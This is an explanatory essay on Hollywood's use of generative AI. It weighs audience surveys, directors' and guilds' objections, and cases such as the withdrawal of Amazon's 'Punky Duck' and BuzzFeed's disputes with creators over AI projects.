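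The film's selection for Tribeca shows that the festival's programmers thought it worth showing, but not whether audiences liked it. The film also combines the most sympathetic reason for using AI with one of the public's main fears, which is not knowing what is real. Viewers with that fear have more reason to worry about AI-generated pictures of a recent massacre than about an AI-generated spaceship.

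The columnist Catherine Thorbecke was much more positive after attending an AI film festival. She had expected slop but was surprised by how much humanity she found on screen, according to the summary of her article *AI didn’t ruin these films. It made them possible* (Thorbecke, 2026). Her change of mind is more persuasive because she arrived as a sceptic. But festivals show the films their programmers consider best, to people who chose to come. Her reaction is good evidence that AI films can move a viewer, but it tells us little about how often they do.

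The quality of AI output is also changing quickly. Jeffrey Katzenberg, who has a commercial interest because he is starting an AI studio, said this autumn that AI output had been "slop" until a couple of months earlier, according to TechRadar's *‘There is nothing like human’*. If he is even partly right, comments on Aronofsky's January episodes are already a poor guide to how people would react to the look of newer work, though they may still show how people feel about replacing film crews. The Romanian director Radu Jude told The New Yorker that American festival audiences objected to AI in his work because of film jobs, while the issue seemed less important in Romania because "we don't have a big industry".

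Ticket sales for an AI film would be better evidence than comments of whether audiences object. *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, an independent science-fiction film made with AI, was due to open in American cinemas on 4 December 2026, so it is too early to judge its sales. Poor sales would be hard to interpret, since most independent science-fiction films sell few tickets anyway.

### Has the public rejected AI, as Nolan says?

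While promoting *The Odyssey* in July, Christopher Nolan told AFP that he had never seen investors and technology companies adopt something the public had "so thoroughly rejected" (Oman Observer, *People 'disdain' AI, says director Christopher Nolan*). He told The Telegraph that the younger generation was "utterly rejecting it" (Gamereactor, *Christopher Nolan says younger generations are "utterly rejecting" AI slop*).

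Audiences do not object to AI in general. Nearly three-quarters of the people in Hub's survey had used it. But while 40% were completely comfortable with ordinary people using AI for personal reasons, only about a fifth felt the same about companies using it commercially.

Nolan is closer to the truth about films. Large majorities reject AI leads and most people reject AI scripts, but they don't reject AI effects. Nolan also expects AI to provide useful "imaging tools", so he and the public may disagree less than the headlines suggest. His claim about young people fits Luminate's results for 18- to 24-year-olds, but not its results for teenagers or NRG's finding that 39% of Generation Z had some interest. Nolan is also president of the Directors Guild (Lindsay, 2026, *Christopher Nolan Says AI Is Hitting at 'Exactly the Wrong Time'*), whose members have jobs to protect.

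Nolan's own success has become part of the argument. *‘He’s an analog man in a digital AI world’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that *The Odyssey*, made without AI cost-cutting, matched its $250m budget in ticket sales in three days. It went on to pass $1bn worldwide. But the summer's *Spider-Man* film also passed $1bn, according to Fortune (2026), and few people would credit that to a preference for filming on location. Audiences had many reasons to see *The Odyssey*, including Nolan's name and a cast led by Matt Damon. Its takings show that an expensive film can still succeed without AI savings, but they don't show that people bought tickets for that reason.

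## Why has opposition not stopped AI use, and where has it succeeded?

Most Americans object to AI actors and AI-written scripts, and some of Hollywood's most successful directors reject generative AI. Studios have still kept adopting it, partly because opponents want different things and studios can meet some of their demands without using less AI.

### What opponents want

Suppose a studio trains a model only on its own films, pays everyone who worked on them, labels every generated shot and then lays off half its artists. People who wanted consent, payment or disclosure would have few complaints left, but the laid-off artists would still be out of work, and people who oppose any use of generative AI in film-making would still object.

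Kane Parsons, the 20-year-old director of *Backrooms*, comes close to wanting AI abolished. He told The Australian that he gets no enjoyment from AI tools and that using them "defeats the purpose entirely for me", according to Hypefresh's *Backrooms Director Kane Parsons Calls for AI’s Disappearance* (2026). Better software wouldn't answer his objection, because he wants to do the work himself. But his objection is no reason to stop for someone who enjoys the tools, such as Jon Erwin, who told The Economist that he finds them "creatively addictive".

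Guillermo del Toro thinks AI gets an artist "to the middle really fast" but skips the slow work that produces the best ideas. In *Guillermo Del Toro On What Artists Lose When Using AI* (Lang, 2026), he describes designing the Pale Man, the monster in *Pan's Labyrinth* with eyes in its hands. The sculpture began as an old man with a face. Del Toro then saw a photograph of a manta ray and, at another time, the poster for the horror film *Phantasm*. He decided to remove the face, and then to put the eyes on the hands. He says he had these ideas because he had lived with the creature for a month or two.

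This is a good argument about design, and it holds even if AI images look good. Del Toro could generate 50 monster designs in a day and still spend two months thinking about them, but a producer who saw a usable design on the first day might not pay him to. The argument is much weaker against software that removes a stunt wire, because filmmakers don't want unexpected results from that task.

Christopher Nolan worries more about who is promoting AI and why. In July he told the French journalist Hugo Travers that AI is a Trojan horse "made of glass", because everybody can see what is inside, Dawn reports. He isn't hostile to new equipment, and shot *The Odyssey* with newly developed Imax cameras. A studio can accept that an AI tool works well and still worry about depending on its supplier.

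Other campaigners mainly want consent and payment. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt told Vanity Fair that AI models have "zero value at all" without the human work that developers train them on, and he wants developers to share revenue with the people who made that work. In December 2025 he helped launch the Creators Coalition on AI, which called for consent and payment for training material, protection for jobs, and safeguards against deepfakes, but said it was not rejecting AI outright. Developers could pay and carry on, although it would be hard to work out how much any one film had contributed to a generated clip.

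Licensing training material does not satisfy people who object to AI itself. The actor Natasha Lyonne objects to training without permission, and she co-founded an AI studio, Asteria, whose partner Moonvalley trained its video model only on licensed material. Film purists still attacked her, accusing her of using the late David Lynch's reputation to promote her company.

Requiring consent doesn't protect jobs. David Goyer, the former showrunner of *Foundation*, told Vanity Fair that his effects supervisor expected the work to need perhaps 200 artists instead of 500. A studio could treat all 500 fairly on consent and still stop hiring 300 of them. In September, DreamWorks co-founder Jeffrey Katzenberg urged artists to negotiate consent, credit and pay. Lang (2026) points out in *Katzenberg On AI In Animation, Artist Jobs, And Compensation* that Katzenberg left the question of displaced jobs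 mostly unanswered.

### What supporters say

George Lucas compared opponents of AI to people who objected to the first cars because a horse and cart was safer, and said, "There's nothing you can do about it." That prediction is not a reason to welcome AI. The history of cars also gives his opponents some encouragement, because people who worried about safety won driving tests, speed limits and seat belts, even though they didn't get rid of cars.

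Ted Sarandos of Netflix argues that "it takes great artists to make something great", and that AI will give them better tools. He may well be right, but that won't reassure people who are worried about jobs. Erwin argues more specifically that AI can make stunts safer and make possible films that studios would otherwise refuse. *Dreams of Violets*, the AI-generated drama about killings in Iran, is probably a better example of such a film than Erwin's own work.

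Darren Aronofsky argues that if technology platforms are going to fill people's phones with disposable AI video, film-makers should learn to tell better stories with the same tools. Bryn Mooser, who runs Asteria with Lyonne, hopes AI can bring back effects work that studios have sent abroad. He asks opponents whether Hollywood is working for them now. That's a fair question, but if AI brings a shot back to Los Angeles by letting one artist do the work of three, the city gains only one job.

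### Why adoption has continued

No guild demanded a general ban. The writers tried in 2023 to keep AI out of scriptwriting but settled for rules on credit and pay, while the actors concentrated on consent. Those contracts made it harder to object when a studio uses AI within the rules. The Next Web concludes that people now argue about who consents and who profits rather than whether to use AI. This explanation fits the evidence well, although the guilds may have bargained over terms because they didn't expect to win a ban.

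The film-makers who object also rarely control the companies they work for. Parsons's interview appeared in early June, when his film *Backrooms* was on its way to becoming A24's highest-grossing. A24 still announced a partnership with Google DeepMind on 22 June. Storyboard artists have less influence than the director of a studio's biggest hit, so they are unlikely to dissuade it from using AI.

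Secrecy also helps AI use survive opposition, because people can't boycott what they don't know about. Goyer suspects that chatbots write many of the notes he gets from networks, but he can't prove it. He has also used an AI tool to help cut a three-minute scene to two minutes, and no viewer could have detected its use. Netflix announced about 300 titles without listing them, and critics complained about the number but did not force it to drop any known title. *Punky Duck*, by contrast, had a famous director's name on it and lasted two days.

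But secrecy can't explain why opposition didn't stop *Castle Walls*, which was openly made with AI. *Amazon Has TV's First Fully AI-Made Series. There's No Going Back* (Barmack, 2026) reports that Prime Video was streaming the two-part Turkish melodrama worldwide by late October. The headline calls the series fully AI-made, though the article says AI did "much of the visual work". Amazon also bought an AI-generated film based on the Turkish crime series *Çukur*. Ay Yapım made both. American guilds have little say over a Turkish production, and American fans are less likely to feel betrayed by its makers. Spreading work across countries therefore seems to protect even some openly AI-made productions, as well as hiding smaller uses of AI among effects firms.

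When work is scarce, people find it harder to refuse money for AI projects. Jorge R. Gutierrez, the creator of *Punky Duck*, had spent years developing projects at the older studios. Amazon approved *Punky Duck* two months after he first pitched it, and he said that taking a chance on an original idea "feels like a miracle these days". The shortage of work may also have made guild members less willing to strike in 2026, when the writers' main concern was their health plan. But actors won stronger AI rules that year than in 2023, despite the fall in employment.

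Competition from online video only partly explains Hollywood's use of AI in film. The television producer Evan Shapiro calculates that people aged 13 to 54 in America and seven other large markets spend more time on YouTube than on Disney, Fox, Paramount, NBCUniversal and Warner Bros. Discovery combined. That gives those companies a good reason to use AI to cut old series into clips for phones, but less reason to put AI shots in feature films. The calculation also leaves out Netflix and Amazon, which have been the most open about using AI.

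Micro-dramas put some pressure on studios to use AI. Faber puts the Chinese market for these serials at $14bn, and their makers increasingly use AI instead of actors. A studio that wants to compete in that market will need to make episodes very cheaply. But Shapiro doubts that micro-dramas threaten good films and series, and no major studio has publicly dropped its human cast to compete with them.

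Opponents have lost some famous allies. Creative Artists Agency says its clients are now interested in AI if they get "consent, controls and compensation". The agency still objects to unauthorised copying, and in 2025 it warned that OpenAI's Sora app exposed clients to "significant risk". Martin Scorsese has backed a start-up that generates storyboard images, which he called "creatively freeing". These choices don't commit other actors and directors, but a campaign gets less attention when its best-known potential supporters are negotiating licences.

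Hollywood's attitude to AI has also moved from caution to acceptance and often eager cooperation, according to Demiańczuk's *Kino etycznego niepokoju* (2026) in the Polish weekly *Polityka*. He thinks the AI-corrected Hungarian in *The Brutalist* now looks innocent. When people get used to one use of AI, a slightly bolder one is less likely to shock them.

### Is AI like the digital camera?

The Economist suggests that film-makers may eventually accept AI as they accepted digital cameras. Established directors once saw those cameras as a threat to the prestige of their craft, and now only purists such as Nolan avoid them.

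The comparison works for cost and taste. Cheap cameras helped newcomers like Erwin make films, and directors who disliked the early digital picture often changed their minds as it improved. The few who still preferred film could keep using it if they had enough money and influence. Digital technology also eliminated jobs, especially in film laboratories and projection booths, but studios and cinemas switched anyway.

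The comparison with digital cameras works much less well for consent. A company can build a digital camera without copying thousands of films. A director who wants to film Tom Cruise still needs him to agree, whereas a video model can produce a convincing likeness of him from a two-line prompt. Better digital cameras resolved many of the old complaints about picture quality, but better AI models make the complaint about imitation worse because they can copy an actor more closely.

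BuzzFeed has used a different comparison to defend *Cupcake & Friends*, which Amazon approved alongside *Punky Duck*. According to Cartoon Brew's *‘Good Advice Cupcake’ Creator Loryn Brantz Condemns BuzzFeed’s AI Animation Plans*, BuzzFeed likened its use of AI to Walt Disney adopting Xerox machines to make "inbetweening" easier. In-betweeners draw the frames between an animator's main poses, but Disney used the machines to copy finished drawings onto transparent sheets. This replaced much of the work of hand inkers, but the machines copied only drawings that Disney's artists had made for the same film. A video model can draw the in-between frames itself, using what it learnt from other people's animation.

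### What happened to *Punky Duck*

Amazon approved *Punky Duck* on 27 May 2026. The series was to follow a punk duck and his friend Smiley Cat through an alternative Los Angeles, according to TheWrap's *Jorge Gutierrez Drops Out of Amazon’s GenAI Series After Backlash*. Amazon reportedly gave each of its three AI-generated animated series five weeks to finish a pilot episode, to show how much faster AI could make production (The Express Tribune's *Amazon announces three AI generated animated series using GenAI*).

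Gutierrez was an unlikely person to front the project because he was known for the handmade look of *The Book of Life* and for standing up for artists, and had criticised generative AI online in each of the three previous years. He called the series "a big experiment" and said he wanted artists to drive the technology. Many artists and fans saw his involvement as a betrayal, and someone edited his Wikipedia page to call him a "sellout".

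His peers objected too. Kotaku (2026) reports that del Toro, who had produced Gutierrez's *The Book of Life*, spent the day after the announcement promoting animation "made by humans for humans". He didn't mention Gutierrez, but people in animation could easily make the connection.

That Thursday Gutierrez wrote that he would leave his comments open so that angry people could "get it all out". He said he would report death threats and asked people to leave his wife and son alone, according to Bleeding Cool's *Jorge R. Gutierrez Cutting Ties with Amazon/AI Animation Program*. On Friday he apologised to those he had upset and said he would not make the series. Graphika's *Reactionary Fandoms Post Outrage at Amazon MGM Studios’ AI-Assisted Animation Program* (2026) counted 4.1 million views of his announcement.

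Gutiérrez did not say at the time why he had changed his mind, Lang noted. In September he told Variety that people had sent him and his wife death threats and published the family's home address. GeekTyrant's *Animator Jorge Gutiérrez Quickly Killed His Own Amazon Show After Death Threats* quotes him as saying, "My intentions were good, but I was taking my family to hell." Amazon told him to do whatever was best for his family.

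Gutierrez faced both protest and threats. Del Toro's posts, angry comments and calls for a boycott left him free to disagree and carry on, though with some damage to his reputation, while death threats and the publication of his address made carrying on dangerous. Threats are also a poor guide to how many people object, since a few people can send many. His apology suggests that the criticism hurt, and in his later account he puts his family's safety first. Nobody can tell whether he would have stayed if he had faced only criticism, so *Punky Duck* is weak evidence that legitimate protest can stop a series.

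Gutierrez thinks the affair will leave artists out of decisions about AI, because those who try to take part are "crucified". That is plausible, and film-makers who saw what happened to him have another reason to use AI without telling anyone.

In November, Jorge Gutiérrez joined Heeboo, a website where animators build an audience while they develop their own characters. He is contributing *El Guapo vs. the Narco Vampires*, an animated project for adults, and the site plans to open its first fan communities in January 2027, according to Lang (2026), in *Jorge Gutiérrez, Emily Brundige Lead Heeboo's Founding Slate*. His withdrawal didn't stop Amazon from offering AI-made television, since Prime Video was streaming *Castle Walls* five months after he withdrew.

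### Where else objections changed the outcome

*Chikn Nuggit*, a BuzzFeed web series about a golden retriever, is a better example of successful protest. Its creator, Kyra Kupetsky, quit on 5 March 2026 because BuzzFeed planned to use the character in an AI project. Fans threatened to stop watching all BuzzFeed content. Within days, after talks, BuzzFeed agreed to leave the character out and Kupetsky stayed, according to The Daily Dot's *Bullying works* (2026). The headline quotes a fan, but the article describes ordinary forms of pressure rather than bullying.

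Daniel I (2026), who organised a petition about the series, wanted to stop BuzzFeed from using an artist's work without the artist's approval. He expected the AI project to continue without the character and was "fine with" that. This demand was easier for BuzzFeed to accept because the company did not have to give up AI.

Less than three months later, BuzzFeed refused a similar demand. Loryn Brantz, who created the Good Advice Cupcake while working there, had pleaded with its chief executive not to turn the character over to AI. When Amazon announced *Cupcake & Friends*, she called it "an assault on artists everywhere" and urged a boycott. BuzzFeed replied that her opposition "cannot determine how BuzzFeed develops IP that it owns".

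Kupetsky and Brantz made much the same objection to BuzzFeed. But Kupetsky was still making her show, and BuzzFeed stood to lose her. Brantz had left, and BuzzFeed already had other people working on the character and an order from Amazon to fulfil. BuzzFeed hasn't said which of these mattered, but the contrast suggests that a company is more likely to heed a creator's objection when it still needs the creator.

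Legal worries have also kept AI out of a film. The director Timur Bekmambetov told Vanity Fair that Amazon's executives told him not to use any AI voices, images or effects in *Mercy*, a thriller about an AI judge. Disputes over copyright and consent probably delayed Amazon's use of AI on screen, but by May 2026 the studio was paying for AI-made series.

OpenAI changed its rules more quickly. Its Sora app initially let users generate characters unless the owners opted out. After a few days of complaints from the industry, OpenAI began requiring the owners' permission, which sharply reduced the number of recognisable characters and people. The app still topped Apple's download chart. As with ByteDance's later promise of safeguards, opponents limited what people could make with the tool but did not stop them from using it.

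Some objections have had no visible effect. Orson Welles's estate called a plan to use AI to recreate 43 lost minutes of *The Magnificent Ambersons* "disappointing", but the project continued, and his daughter Beatrice later softened her view. A24 kept its deal with Google despite its fans' anger.

Protest has not kept generative AI out of Hollywood, though most organised opponents did not aim to. It has helped make studios more cautious about AI actors and won performers more control over copies of themselves. It has also kept at least one character out of an AI project that the character's creator opposed. It has done much less to limit AI in background effects, planning pictures and other work that audiences rarely notice. Opponents whose main concern is jobs have gained least, because a studio can obey consent rules and still hire fewer people.
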